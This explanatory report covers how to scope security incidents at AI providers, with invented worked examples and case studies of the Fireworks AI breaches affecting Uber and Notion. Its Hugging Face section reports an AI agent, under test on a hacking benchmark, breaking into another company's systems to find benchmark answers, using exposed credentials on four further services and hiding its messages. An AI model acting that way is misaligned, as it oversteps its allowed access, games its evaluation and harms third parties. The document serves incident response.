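# Scoping security incidents at AI providers and their enterprise customers

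## What AI providers share among customers and what the scope of an incident means

An AI provider runs AI models, or the platform on which they run, for other companies. A customer's program sends text, images or files over the internet to the provider's servers, where a model processes them and returns the result. Many customers build the models into their own products, such as a writing assistant, a help desk or a tool that reads scanned documents. These companies are the provider's enterprise customers. The people and firms that use their products are end customers, who usually have no contract with the AI provider and may not know its name.

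An AI provider serves many companies from the same account system and the same copies of a model, and often from the same machines. An intruder who gets into any of these can reach several companies and, through them, their end customers. The scope of a security incident is the set of customers, data and systems it reached, and the period during which it reached them. Working out the scope starts with establishing what the provider held, for whom, and where.

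### The layers of an AI service

Every customer of an AI provider has an account. At Fireworks AI, a US company that runs open-weight models (models whose makers publish them for anyone to run), all of a customer's deployments, training jobs and API keys belong to its account, according to the company's *Glossary*. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove which account it acts for. Providers also hold names, email addresses, invoices and support requests linked to the account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls these "system data" and separates them from customer content, which includes prompts, outputs and files. A customer that chooses the region where OpenAI stores its content cannot do the same for system data. Even a customer with strict terms for its prompts therefore has a record in the account and billing system that all customers share.

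An API key is a type of secret, meaning a password, access key or token that lets a program or person into a system. Providers hold the keys they issue and any keys that customers deposit so that a job on the provider's servers can fetch data from elsewhere. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks AI stored secrets for customers' evaluation jobs, which test a model's output. Deposited keys deserve particular attention because they may give access to systems that the provider does not run and cannot inspect.

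Whether prompts and datasets are kept after the request ends depends on the provider, the model and the feature the customer used. The table compares OpenAI's terms with those in Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which applies to its Claude models, and in Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention*. The last column covers caches, where a provider stores a model's intermediate calculations so that the next request with the same opening costs less.

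| Provider | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Files and jobs | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days, in logs for detecting abuse | Files, fine-tuning jobs and stored conversations stay until the customer deletes them | Encrypted on the server, up to 24 hours |
| Anthropic | Nothing by default; 30 days for Claude Fable 5.2 and five other recent models | Batch jobs 29 days; files until deletion or a set expiry | In memory, for the cache's set lifetime |
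| Fireworks AI | Nothing for open models | Datasets for batch jobs; stored responses up to 30 days | In memory, several minutes |

Many enterprise customers want zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it on request, and Fireworks AI applies it to open models by default, but there are exceptions at all three. Some OpenAI features store content even for customers with the arrangement. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its system to block features that their terms don't cover, and states in a separate help article that it keeps the results of its automated safety checks on customers with zero data retention. An investigator can learn little from the contract about what a customer had in storage, and should ask which features the customer's programs called.

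Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. Many customers use the same base model, while some fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. A common fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the base weights unchanged and produces a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Fireworks AI can serve many adapters from a single running copy of a base model, choosing one for each request. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, instead creates a private copy of a model when a customer tunes it. Theft of an adapter harms the customer that trained it, while theft of base weights mainly harms the model's maker, unless the maker has already published them.

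Fine-tuning also leaves material behind, and a provider's documents may conflict about what remains. One version of Fireworks AI's security documentation says that sensitive training data never persists on its platform, while another says that training can leave datasets, checkpoints (snapshots of a model partway through training), traces and trained models in storage. Determining which description was accurate for a given customer requires inspecting the storage itself.

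All of this runs on the serving platform, the servers and software that receive customers' requests and run the model on them. Customers who pay by the amount of text share a pool of machines, while others reserve graphics processors for a dedicated deployment. A dedicated deployment reduces the risk of a leak between customers, but it still depends on the same account system, staff logins and software as the shared pool.

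Some of the provider's software runs on customers' machines. Fireworks AI supplies a command-line tool and also lets customers use OpenAI's programming library by changing only the API address and key. A tampered release of that library could therefore reach customers of both companies.

Finally, customers share the provider's own suppliers. A subprocessor is a supplier that handles personal data for a company that is itself handling it for someone else. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European addresses, so the text is briefly readable on Cloudflare's systems. Suppliers less involved in running the models also hold data. After an incident at the analytics firm Mixpanel, OpenAI disclosed that Mixpanel had names, email addresses and organisation numbers of people who used OpenAI's developer site.

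### One request, from end customer to provider and back

Suppose a lawyer asks the assistant in Notion, a program for shared documents, when a client's contract ends. The law firm is the end customer and Notion the enterprise customer. Notion describes the process as follows. A language model first writes a search query. Notion's system turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures the meaning of a text, and uses it to search an index of the firm's pages in a database from another supplier, currently Turbopuffer. The system then ranks the pages it finds. A language model receives the best ones with the question and writes an answer, which Notion formats for display.

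A single question can therefore produce at least two calls to AI providers and one to a database company. The model's maker or a separate provider, such as Fireworks AI, may run the model. Whoever runs it receives the relevant pages of the contract along with the lawyer's question.

Each party then keeps different data. The law firm has its documents and the answer. Notion holds the documents and their embeddings, and it deletes a page's embeddings within 60 days after the firm deletes the page. What the AI provider keeps depends on the law firm's Notion plan. On the Enterprise plan, providers of most models keep none of the firm's data after answering, and the few models whose providers do keep it are off until the workspace owner allows them. On cheaper plans, the provider may hold the data for up to 30 days. On every plan, the provider needs some record of usage to bill Notion.

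The request arrives under Notion's key, so the provider's ordinary records identify Notion but may not identify the law firm. That can make stolen text hard to trace to its owner. Most of the Notion transcripts that intruders took from Fireworks AI had no label showing the author or workspace, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). Notion said that its contract barred Fireworks AI from keeping its data.

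### Scope and the four groups

Incident reports tend to use "affected" for several things that four narrower words can distinguish. Data is exposed if the intruder could reach it, accessed if the intruder opened it, copied if the intruder took it away, and misused if someone then used it. Each group is normally a subset of the one before.

Suppose an AI provider has 2,000 enterprise customers. An intruder steals an engineer's password and, for ten days, can open a storage system that holds every customer's datasets and deposited keys. The datasets contain records on six million end customers.

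| Group | Enterprise customers | End customers with records in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 2,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Accessed | 150 | 400,000 |
| Copied | 20 | 90,000 |
| Misused | 3 | none known |

The provider announces that the intruder took data from 20 customers, 1% of those it serves, while a newspaper writes that the break-in exposed the records of six million people. Both are right, because the provider counted companies whose data the intruder copied and the newspaper counted people whose data the intruder could have reached. Even counting only companies, the intruder could have reached 2,000, a hundred times as many as the 20 whose data it copied. According to the surviving logs, someone opened the folders of 150 customers, but the true number may be higher. The count of 20 also depends on logs.

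Secrets complicate the count because an intruder who copies a customer's key also exposes the systems that key opens. The count must then be repeated for those systems, which often belong to a company other than the provider. Computing power does not fit neatly into the four groups either, because an intruder who runs models on the provider's machines at a customer's expense has misused the account without necessarily copying any data.

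Other definitions also separate possible exposure from confirmed disclosure, and laws set their own thresholds. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents, reserves loss of confidentiality for data that an unauthorised person actually observed or received. Verizon's *VERIS Attributes* puts data that was only "potentially exposed" under a separate heading, possession or control. Verizon, a US telecommunications company, also publishes a yearly survey of breaches. The survey counts an event as an incident if it compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the survey counted 22,052 incidents and 12,195 breaches for the year to October 2024. The difference of 9,857 includes attacks that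 only stopped a service as well as exposures that nobody could confirm, so it doesn't measure how often exposed data escapes theft.

### Theft and tampering

An intruder may also alter models or data. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts public AI models and datasets, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. It stated separately that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

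Investigators need to count affected customers differently for theft and for tampering. For a theft, they look for customers whose data was in the system while the intruder had access. Tampering affects anyone who ran or downloaded the altered item afterwards, which can include companies that signed up after the intruder had left. A provider can cancel a stolen key within minutes, but it can't retrieve a stolen document. An altered model or program keeps doing harm until every customer has replaced its copy.

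How far an alteration spreads depends on where and when it is made. Altered base weights can change the answers that every user of the model receives, whereas an altered adapter changes one customer's. Amazon Bedrock offers models from several makers. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS keeps one deployment account per maker in each region and copies the maker's software into it. An intruder who alters the software before delivery therefore reaches Bedrock's customers as well as the maker's own. An alteration made only on the maker's servers after delivery doesn't affect Amazon's copy until the next delivery.

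### Why each side sees only part of the evidence

The provider can see its employees' logins, its storage systems and its servers. The enterprise customer knows what a dataset contained, which end customers the records describe, and whether anyone has used a deposited key in the customer's systems. They need each other's information to complete the table above. In the invented case, the provider could fill in the first column, but only the customers could supply most of the second.

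A customer's alarms may not go off when an intruder comes in through a provider. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes a filing in which Uber said its alarms weren't triggered because the intruder used valid credentials and data flows already open to its service provider.

Customers can also request logs from the provider, with limits that vary. Fireworks AI records every read, write and deletion of stored data, but offers these logs only to Enterprise accounts. An API search of them without a start date returns only the previous 30 days. Mistral AI labels each log entry by who acted. Its *Audit logs reference* shows that one label, "OTHER", covers system processes, external systems and operations by Mistral's own staff. An intruder with a stolen staff login could therefore appear under the same label as routine maintenance.

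Customers may not have their own records either. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock can log the time, caller, model, input and output of each request, but logging is off by default and, even when enabled, misses calls made through some of Bedrock's endpoints. A customer that never enabled logging cannot read what someone who stole its key asked the model.

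Zero data retention leaves less content for an intruder to steal, but also less for an investigator to read. Under a scheme that OpenAI previewed in August 2026, customers with zero data retention keep their content on their own infrastructure while automated systems check it for dangerous use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) specifies that the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert. It can also be unclear whether a provider keeps even a basic record of traffic. Fireworks AI states in its glossary that it stores no request logs for open models, yet it also writes that it logs metadata such as the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in a request. That number would show an investigator how heavily someone had used a stolen key.

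When one firm makes a model and another runs it, a third company may hold part of the evidence. Anthropic handles the data of customers who use its models through Claude Platform on AWS, whereas Amazon handles it for those who use the same models through Bedrock. The rules also change. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* stated that Bedrock shared prompts to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. By December, Anthropic stated that the retained data stays within the cloud provider's environment. A customer asking whether a break-in at Anthropic could have reached its Bedrock prompts would need to know which rule applied on the day the prompts were sent.

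## How an investigator traces a compromise from provider to customers

Evidence of a break-in at an AI provider is spread across several companies, so an investigator starts with the first thing the intruder controlled and works outward. This is often an identity, meaning any account the provider's systems recognise, such as an engineer's login or the account a program runs under. Anyone with its password or key can do whatever the account is permitted to do. The investigator then moves to the systems the identity can open, the customers with data there, and finally those customers' own systems.

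### The procedure

1. Fix the entry point and the earliest possible time. The entry point is the first identity or machine the intruder controlled. The period starts when the intruder could first have used it, which may be well before the first suspicious log entry. If a password leaked on 1 March and the first odd login came on 5 March, the investigator counts from 1 March until some record rules out earlier use.
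2. List every system the stolen identity could reach during that period. Current permissions are a poor guide, because engineers usually tighten them as soon as they discover a break-in. The investigator needs the permissions in force at the time.
3. Match each system to the customers whose data or secrets it held. Former customers belong on the list if their files or backups remained.
4. Check the access records. They show which files and secrets someone opened with the stolen identity, and when. The identity's real owner may have been working at the same time, so the investigator has to separate the two, for example by network address or device.
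5. Sort the customers into exposed, accessed, copied and misused. Where records are missing, a customer stays in the exposed group and its further status is undetermined.
6. Give each customer its part: the files and secrets involved, the times, and the network addresses the intruder used. The customer can then search its own logs and report whether anyone used its keys.
7. Repeat the steps for every secret the intruder could have taken. Each one is a new stolen identity with its own earliest possible time. The search ends when no remaining secret opens a system that is not already on the list.

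*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the third revision of SP 800-61, the incident-handling guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues left out detailed instructions of this kind because techniques change too often and vary too much between organisations, but their general recommendations support several of the steps. They advise investigators to establish the sequence of events and the systems involved in each, and to keep refining early estimates of scope. They also warn that investigators who check only the known targets may underestimate an incident and leave the intruder active elsewhere. At an AI provider, this risk is greatest in the last step, because deposited keys lead to networks that the provider's staff do not monitor.

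### A graph of identities and assets

The procedure amounts to searching a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are identities, assets (such as databases, storage systems and servers) and customers. Arrows run from each identity to every asset it can open, from each asset to every identity whose password, key or token it contains, and from each asset to every customer whose data or secrets it holds.

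Each arrow also has dates. If a store contained a staff token until 3 March and the intruder first reached the store on 5 March, the investigator doesn't count systems that can be opened only with that token, unless the intruder could also reach a backup containing it.

Starting from the stolen identity, the investigator follows the arrows in order of time and marks every customer they lead to. Let U be the number of customers marked, and L the number whose data the logs show the intruder opening. If A is the true number of customers whose data the intruder accessed, then

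L ≤ A ≤ U.

The systems and data an attacker could have reached set an upper bound on the compromise, and logged access sets a lower bound. The upper bound is too low if the access graph is missing a connection, for instance because someone gave an account more rights than the documentation lists, so investigators should read permissions from the systems themselves. The lower bound is too high if the account's real owner made some of the logged reads.

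Replacing a key is a small inconvenience compared with the risk of leaving a stolen one active, so it makes sense for every customer counted in U to replace its keys. But the provider can confirm that someone opened a customer's data only if that customer is counted in L.

### An invented provider

An AI provider has 10,000 enterprise customers. On 1 March an intruder steals an engineer's login and uses it until 10 March. The login gives access to a store that holds the secrets of 400 customers. The provider discovers the theft weeks later and copies its storage logs to a safe place on 4 April. It keeps these logs for 30 days, so the copies begin on 5 March and cover only six of the ten days the intruder had access. They show that the intruder read the secrets of 40 customers during those six days.

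The intruder could have reached the secrets of 400 customers, or 4% of the total, and the logs show reads for 40, so the number affected is between 40 and 400. The logs cover only the last six of the ten days, so the intruder may have read the other 360 customers' secrets during the first four. Scaling the 40 up to ten days would require an assumption about how evenly the intruder worked. The provider can instead narrow the range by checking when each customer first deposited a secret. Suppose 60 of the 400 did so on or after 5 March, so that the logs cover the whole time their secrets were in the store. If ten of those 60 have recorded reads, the provider can clear the other 50, and the upper bound falls to 350.

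Customers can help fill the gap. If a customer finds that someone used its key from the intruder's address on 2 March, the intruder must have copied the key during the unlogged days. A customer that finds no such use cannot rule out that the key was copied, because the intruder may not have used it yet.

Finally, the provider looks at what else was in the store. One of the secrets was the provider's own, a deployment token created on 6 March. The token gave access to a second store holding datasets from 1,200 customers, 150 of whom also had secrets in the first. The number of exposed customers rises to 400 + 1,200 − 150 = 1,450. The second store's logs cover every day since the token was created, and they show that the intruder opened the datasets of 25 customers. Five of them were among the 40 already known, and the other 20 had no secrets in the first store.

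| Stage of the investigation | Exposed | Accessed, at least | Accessed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First store: permissions and recorded reads | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| After clearing customers with complete logs | 400 | 40 | 350 |
| After following the deployment token | 1,450 | 60 | 370 |

The second store more than tripled the number of exposed customers but barely changed the range for customers whose data was accessed, because its logs were complete for the relevant period. If the token had existed since February, the intruder could have read it on 1 March, and the investigator could not have ruled out access to the 1,200 customers' data during the same four unlogged days.

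If the provider had copied its logs on 31 March, they would have covered all ten days, but by 10 April they would have held nothing from the intrusion.

Only the enterprise customers can find out how many end customers were affected. Suppose one of the 40 is an insurer whose key gave access to an archive of claims from 25,000 people. If the insurer's logs show that the intruder opened the files of 3,000 of them, its count ranges from the 3,000 known to be affected to the 25,000 who could be. The provider could not have worked out either number.

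### The records an investigator needs and what removes them

| Record | What it establishes | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity logs | When, and from which address, someone used the stolen identity | Early logins, if retention is short |
| Storage reads | Which customers' files and secrets someone opened | Everything, if nobody enabled read logging |
| Request identifiers | Which customer a stolen prompt or answer belongs to | The link, if the provider did not store the identifier with the text |
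| Deployment history | Which version of a program or model ran on which servers, and when | Old versions, after a rebuild or deletion |
| Outbound traffic | How much data left, when, and to which address | The content, which traffic records often lack |

A request identifier is a code attached to a single call. If the enterprise customer stores that code with its end customer's name, the two companies can match a stolen transcript to its owner without the provider learning the name. Deployment history is mostly useful in tampering cases, where the investigator needs to know who ran the altered version.

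These records are most easily lost when a short retention period ends, and the provider can prevent this by copying them as soon as it suspects a compromise. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the content of prompts and answers, or sometimes the records that would link them to a customer.

An investigator can place little weight on logs stored on a machine that the intruder controlled, since the intruder may have deleted entries. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring log data to a small number of log servers. Those servers belong on the graph as well, because if the stolen identity could write to them, an empty log doesn't rule out a compromise.

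A provider's own engineers may also destroy evidence if they wipe and rebuild a server to restore service quickly before anyone has copied its disks and memory. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to balance quick recovery against thorough investigation. They also caution against deliberately leaving an intruder in place to gather evidence, because the intruder may reach more systems. A provider can often preserve the evidence without leaving the intruder in place by disconnecting the server from the network, copying its disks and memory, and then rebuilding it, although customers wait somewhat longer for the service to return.

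### Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on a benchmark of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face concluded that the agent was looking for the benchmark's answers. It published its first disclosure on 16 July, before it knew whose agent was responsible, and a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

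The investigators combined Hugging Face's own logs, including those from the servers that process datasets, with records from an outside server that the agent had used as a base. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from that server while stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July from the two sets of records. Most investigators cannot count on obtaining the intruder's own logs.

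Even with this much evidence, Hugging Face at first confused the length of the campaign with the time the agent spent inside its infrastructure. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agent was inside that infrastructure for only about two and a half, from 11 July. The shorter period is the relevant one for Hugging Face's customers, while the owners of other services the agent used should count from 9 July.

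#### Reading the evidence with an open-weight model

Hugging Face had language models do most of the reading because there were too many actions for people to read in the time available. The models built a timeline, listed the credentials the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

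The model helped to decode messages that the agent had disguised. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encoding. The rest were also in the logs, so log coverage depends partly on whether investigators can read the records.

A model can also overlook a credential. Hugging Face limited the harm from such mistakes by replacing more secrets than those it knew the agent had touched and by advising its users to replace their access tokens. Both measures were based on the upper bound of possible exposure.

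#### Checks for alteration and copying

Hugging Face had to check for tampering because the agent had gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's internal source code. The table combines details from noze and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file.

| Question | What Hugging Face checked | Finding |
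|---|---|---|
| Did the agent change the source code? | Code changes, branches and automated workflows | No unauthorised change |
| Did it alter published software? | Digests of packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) | All matched the expected values |
| Did it copy the internal database in bulk? | Records of network traffic | No sign of bulk copying |
| Did it alter the database? | Activity from the servers examined | No writes |

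The check on published software is the strongest, because a matching digest shows that a file is the expected one, whatever the agent did elsewhere. It would miss changes the intruder made before anyone calculated the expected digest, so the review of code changes matters too. The finding on copying is weaker. noze writes that traffic records "rule out bulk extraction", but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no bulk copying in the logs reviewed doesn't show that no data left.

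SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article by a threat intelligence company, describes two public repositories where the agent had stored its working material. The company's monitoring listed 544 objects there and retrieved 510, including files taken during the intrusion. Anyone else who found the repositories while they were public could have downloaded the files too. An investigator should add repositories like these to the graph as new assets and check who else could open them.

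Hugging Face reported that the customer data the agent opened consisted of five datasets and some records of search queries. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reported three partial datasets instead, citing a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit association, had compiled with Hugging Face's input. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as writing that the five datasets stored solutions to the benchmark's challenges, but Hugging Face later wrote only that the datasets' names and files suggested a connection to such challenges and solutions.

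An investigator also can't learn much from the five datasets about how far the agent could have gone. The agent opened one collection of secrets containing 136 keys, and Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to read stores of credentials and keys. Blocked attempts show where the intruder tried to go and failed, which is better evidence than a permission list alone.

#### Uneven activity and partial logs

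The daily totals reported by noze show why counting days is a crude measure of log coverage.

| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

If Hugging Face had lost its records for 10 and 13 July, two of the five days, it would have lost only 13% of the actions. Losing the records for 11 July alone would have removed 44%. The outside company's collection covers upload times spanning eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign, but the agent was extending its access during that period. In the invented example, the four unlogged days could likewise contain much more or much less than 40% of the intruder's reads.

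#### Connecting the two companies' inquiries

OpenAI was separately investigating the same agent. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 16 July, after the first disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected it. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the credentials linked the two companies' investigations to a single incident. The companies might have found this connection sooner by exchanging lists of stolen secrets.

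OpenAI (2026) then found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The models had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. OpenAI reported no evidence of wider effects on the services or their other accounts, and said it would notify the services' owners directly.

The number of customers in scope depends on whether the attacker compromised the provider or a customer's account. One organisation drawn into the incident was a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Forlini reports that Hugging Face amended its account of the incident to make clear that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. A compromised account belonging to one Modal customer puts that customer in scope, whereas a compromise of Modal itself could have put all its customers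 in scope.

### Privacy and traceability

Depending on their terms, providers keep ordinary prompts for anywhere from zero to 30 days, and a setting can change which terms apply to a customer. Notion administrators, for example, can turn on models that retain data. An investigator therefore needs the customer's contract and the history of its settings.

When a provider stores prompts for a limited time, an intruder can copy them and the provider may later be unable to tell customers what they contained. Suppose the invented provider also stored all prompts for 30 days, in a system that the engineer's login could open. Over ten days, the intruder could have copied prompts sent during those days or the 30 days before them. By 10 April the provider would have deleted all of them on schedule, but the intruder might still have the copies. Under zero data retention, the intruder could have seen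 only requests passing through the servers during the ten days, and only if the login gave access to them.

If a provider pauses deletion as soon as it suspects a theft, it preserves the evidence but keeps prompts for longer than it promised. A contract can settle this in advance, for example by allowing the provider to keep an encrypted copy that only investigators can open.

An investigator can do much of the tracing without the content of prompts or outputs. To establish that a customer's data was accessed, the investigator needs to know which identity opened which object, when, and which customer the object belonged to. The provider can log all of that without storing prompt text, and the enterprise customer usually knows what its own files contained. The strongest reason to keep content is that the text of an unlabeled stolen transcript may be the only clue to its owner. Storing a request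 identifier with the text would remove most of the need to keep content for this purpose.

Such logs can also expose customers. The only customer records that the agent read at Hugging Face, apart from the five datasets, were operational metadata about search queries, and a search query can reveal what a company is working on. Logs with customer names or search terms therefore need their own access controls and a deletion date. To be useful for tracing, they must be kept for longer than the provider usually takes to discover an intrusion.

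Investigators also need to verify zero data retention after a break-in. An empty log could mean that the service stored nothing or that its logging failed. To find out which, they have to examine the storage itself, including temporary files, error reports and backups, before engineers rebuild the servers.

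## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026 and the customers they reached

Intruders broke into Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. More than 10,000 companies use its service, including Notion, the coding-tool company Cursor and the legal technology firm Harvey. Uber, Notion and Cursor have each disclosed what they lost. Their accounts and Fireworks AI's notices show how the damage spread from the provider to its customers and then to those customers' users. Other platforms were also affected, and the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

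### The two breaches

In the credential breach, an intruder used Fireworks AI's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. Fireworks AI detected this on 6 October and disclosed it on 9 October. The intruder may have had the credentials for some time before 6 October, so customers searching their own logs should start earlier. Cybernews' *Uber data breach exposes thousands of drivers’ licenses* attributes the credentials to a Fireworks AI employee, but "internal credentials" could also mean the accounts that programs run under. Investigators need to know which, because employee and program accounts usually have different permissions and so reach different customers.

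In the cloud breach, the intruder came in through a supplier. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Fireworks AI as saying that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. The next day, by Fireworks AI's account, an unauthorised party used the cloud company to reach those machines and ran a program on them, which affected more customers' data. Fireworks AI said it noticed the same day. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The file count doesn't show how many customers were affected, because one company may own thousands of files and a single file may describe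 thousands of people.

Fireworks AI linked the credential breach to a criminal group that makes money from LLMjacking, using stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense or selling that access. Claims Journal reported that the company gave no information about who was responsible for the cloud breach. The group's motive doesn't help much with scoping, because thieves looking for model keys may also copy whatever is stored beside them. Uber's driver records, for example, had no obvious use in LLMjacking.

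Fireworks AI hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and notified law enforcement. It replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unnecessary privileges and improved its logging, Cybernews reported. It also tightened the controls on creating new credentials. An intruder who can create credentials may keep access after the provider cancels the stolen ones, so investigators also have to list every credential created during the intrusion.

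### How Fireworks AI's account of the scope changed

Fireworks AI initially reported that the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often keep passwords and keys in them. The company updated its notice on 9 November, 34 days after detecting the breach.

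| What the intruder may have reached | First account | Account of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Environment variables of evaluation jobs, in a limited number of accounts | Secrets, in a limited set of accounts |
| Account and billing data | Not reported | Affected |
| Datasets | No evidence of access to training data | Datasets, in a limited set of accounts |
| Models | No evidence of access | "Incomplete models", in a limited set of accounts |
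| Prompts | No evidence of access | No impact detected on the service that runs models |
| Development machines | The cloud breach had not happened | Reached on 24 October, affecting more customers' data |

The billing data included shipping addresses, payment history, account balances and credit usage, according to Cybernews. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the data did not include card numbers. The intruder also obtained the names, descriptions and creation times of customers' resources on the platform. These can be sensitive even without the resources' contents, since a customer may name a dataset after an unannounced product.

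"Incomplete models" could mean partly trained models or model files that the intruder only partly copied. A customer needs to know which to judge the loss, because a partly trained model may already work well, while part of a file may be useless.

Fireworks AI's first account, as Infobae reported it, covered only what investigators had found so far and did not state the most that the attackers could have reached with the stolen credentials. A customer that had never run an evaluation job could have read that account and concluded that it was safe. Neither account gave the number of customers affected. Fireworks AI had more than 10,000 customers, so "a limited number" could mean ten or a thousand.

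### Uber

Fireworks AI told Uber on 9 October that hackers had stolen its internal credentials and used them to access Uber's account. Uber cut its data connections with Fireworks AI and started a forensic investigation. On 13 October, it determined that the intruder had accessed its data, including drivers' personal information. Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* takes these dates from a notice dated 10 November that Uber filed with California's attorney general. The drivers' records contained names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers.

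Uber's alerts on its environment at Fireworks AI missed the intruder, who was using the provider's own credentials. An alert for unusual behaviour, such as a new network address or a large download, might have caught the intruder, but Uber would first have needed to know what Fireworks AI's normal activity looked like.

The public count of affected drivers rose as filings appeared. Whittaker's *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers' license information in data breach* lists 2,567 people in Massachusetts, 3,430 in South Carolina and 1,873 in Rhode Island, a total of 7,870, with the Illinois figure still pending. Uber then told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people in all, about 19 times the three-state total, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. The early total was a lower bound because each state's figure covered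 only its own residents, so the increase does not mean that Uber discovered a larger theft. Uber has reported no misuse of the data so far and is offering the drivers free credit monitoring.

Uber knew by 13 October that the intruder had reached personal data. As late as 7 November, Infobae was still summarising Fireworks AI's notice as describing access to secrets, with no evidence of access to training data. Both accounts could have been accurate if the driver records were not part of the training data stored at Fireworks AI. They might have been in storage that Uber ran and Fireworks AI could read. Uber's filing supports this explanation by mentioning data flows already open to its provider, but Uber's alerts covered an environment at Fireworks AI, which suggests that at least some data was there. Either way, other customers could not tell from the notice that the intruder had reached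 one company's personal records.

### Notion

Notion used Fireworks AI to run open-weight models that answered users' questions, and to run classification jobs for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their colleagues use Notion's AI assistant. The intruder obtained transcripts from the Insights jobs. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the transcripts contained users' questions and the assistant's answers, but not the results of the assistant's tool calls.

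Fireworks AI first contacted Notion on the evening of 2 November to report that attackers had accessed a small set of data. The initial analysis indicated that this was invented test data with no customer information. On the morning of 3 November, Notion disconnected from Fireworks AI and deleted all its data there. Three days later, Fireworks AI warned that the attackers might have accessed real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed the final set of accessed data, which included the transcripts. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day. Transcripts without names or workspace labels can look much like invented test conversations, which may explain the early mistake.

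Notion said the breach affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. A workspace can belong to one person or to a company with thousands of employees, so this percentage doesn't show how many people were affected.

*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) describes most of the transcripts as unattributable, but Notion identified workspaces to notify. Infobae reports that workspace owners can review the data and send members a link to download their own transcripts. This suggests that "unattributable" describes what a thief could learn from the stolen files. Notion, unlike a thief, could compare the text with conversations in its own systems. A thief could still identify the owner of a transcript if the conversation mentioned a company, a project or a person.

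On 11 November, Notion revoked keys to its own API it had found in affected users' messages. It could not cancel passwords or keys for other companies' services, so it advised users to replace any they had typed into the assistant.

Notion did not explain in its notice why the transcripts were in storage when its contract barred Fireworks AI from keeping its data. Notion may have sent them for classification in batch jobs, which process many records together. Fireworks AI stores datasets for such jobs, so the transcripts could have remained in storage even though the service answering users' questions kept nothing.

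### Cursor

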